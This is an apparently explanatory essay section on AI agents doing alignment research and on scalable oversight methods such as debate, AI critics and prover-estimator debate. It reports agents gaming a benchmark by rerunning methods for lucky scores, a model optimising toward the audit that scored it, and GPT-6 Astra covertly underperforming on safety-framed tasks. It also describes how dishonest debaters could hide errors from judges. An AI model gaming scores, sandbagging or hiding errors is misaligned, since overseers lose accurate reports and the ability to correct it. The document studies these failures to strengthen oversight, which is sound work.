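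### What agents can do when there is a benchmark

AI agents have already done well on a part of safety research where progress is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing unsupported claims.

For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. To calculate the score, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They then took the geometric mean,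 which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, and making no progress on one scores zero.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had offered ideas. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and refine their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably owed their rank to luck.

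The benchmark made this success possible because it let the agents test ideas, so they didn't need to know in advance which ones were good. If only 2% of ideas work well, testing 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, compared with 2% for picking a single idea without testing it. This may also explain why agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Good taste reduces the number of wasted attempts, but each attempt here took only half an hour on one processor.

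A benchmark can't reliably catch damage to an ability it measures poorly. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the model still got worse at following instructions for all ten faults, with scores falling by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the check used too few examples to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. AI judges also graded some of the benchmarks, so the agents could have benefited from those judges' mistakes. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

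In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate the improvement.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument concerns tasks where no such score exists, so these results don't contradict it. People had chosen the ten faults and checked the benchmarks by hand before the agents started. Someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters in a deployed model, and whether there are other faults that nobody has thought to test for.

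An agent's ability on one task also doesn't guarantee its effort on another. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that the model completed about 10% of graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI found no evidence of strategic sabotage, but did find that one grader used in training had, in certain tests, favoured quietly doing less over refusing openly or finishing the job.

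### Debate and critique

Other AI systems might help a principal judge work that he can't judge alone. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. A debater can point to the weakest step in its opponent's argument, so the judge has to assess only that step.

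*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about short stories. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater argued for each. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
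| Person | 60% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because developers would expect stronger models to be more persuasive, and persuasion could just as easily have helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer.

Debate helped less when the judge lacked skill rather than information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on reading, mathematics, programming, logic and other subjects. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to defend one answer. Compared with letting the judge answer unaided, debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when everyone had the same information, since a quotation can't make a judge understand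 a proof.

An AI critic gives the judge a list of possible faults without arguing for a rival answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, partly on programs in which people had planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so human reviewers were still useful as a check on it.

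False objections matter more when nobody can test them. A programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, but a funder has no equivalent way to test a critic's claim that a proposal rests on a doubtful assumption. Every proposal rests on some doubtful assumption, so a capable critic can always find one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. When they judged factual claims about the disease, debate improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics, so how much debate helps may depend on the judge's prior beliefs.

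In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one tried to supervise or catch the other. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger, using a chain of intermediate models if that helped. The estimate was 52% for debate and 10% for finding deliberately hidden flaws in code. These estimates come from fitted curves and simple games, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight, but they suggest that debate may fail about half the time at a gap developers could plausibly face.

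### Breaking work into checkable parts

Dividing a long piece of work into small claims may make it easier to judge. For example, AI judges found more planted faults in research agents' work when they scored it piece by piece. But this approach can miss qualities of the work as a whole. In one case, training against written rubrics produced medical answers that met more of the criteria but that a panel of models judged worse overall.

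A dishonest or confused author can also hide a mistake among many plausible steps. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. Yet a judge who examines any one step will almost certainly find it sound. An honest opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the error, so the judge sees an argument that no one has rebutted.

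Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the exact flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. The proof doesn't establish whether real research arguments meet that condition.

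Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using such methods for safety assessments. The first is that some parts will still need expert judgment about questions such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Dividing the work is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The second is putting the parts back together. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if each step is true, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still estimate the risk at 0.1% when it is 9%.

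### From hidden answers to missing ones

The experiments on debate and critique all use questions whose answers the researchers know and hide from the judge. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the judge had become more accurate or only more confident. But questions with known answers differ from open ones in ways that probably make these methods look better than they are.

A question usually has a known answer because somebody found decisive evidence for it. In Khan and colleagues' test, that evidence was in the story, and the honest debater only had to quote it. On an open question, the best available evidence may be weak on both sides, and a debater may win by arguing more skillfully.

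The right answer was also always one of the two options. Suppose debate leads the judge to the right answer 88% of the time when a debater defends it, but a debater defends it on only half of open research questions. The judge will then be right on 44% of those questions. Two models with similar training may both miss the right answer for the same reason, and their debate could be lively and informative without ever mentioning it.

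Agreement between experts can't replace an answer key either. If two experts reach the same verdict after a debate, one may have corrected the other's misreading, or both may have accepted the same bad argument. Baig and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing each researcher's revised scores with those of a pair who had held a separate discussion. This can reveal a mistake that arose in one pair's discussion, but not one that the whole field makes.

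Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test that come closer to the real problem. One uses questions that specialists can judge but non-specialists can't, and measures how much a method helps the non-specialists. The other uses questions that were open until recent research settled them, too late for the models to have learned the answers. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Success in these tests would be better evidence than success with short stories. But the tests would still rely on questions that somebody managed to settle or errors that somebody knew how to plant, and those may be easier to judge than questions that stay open.
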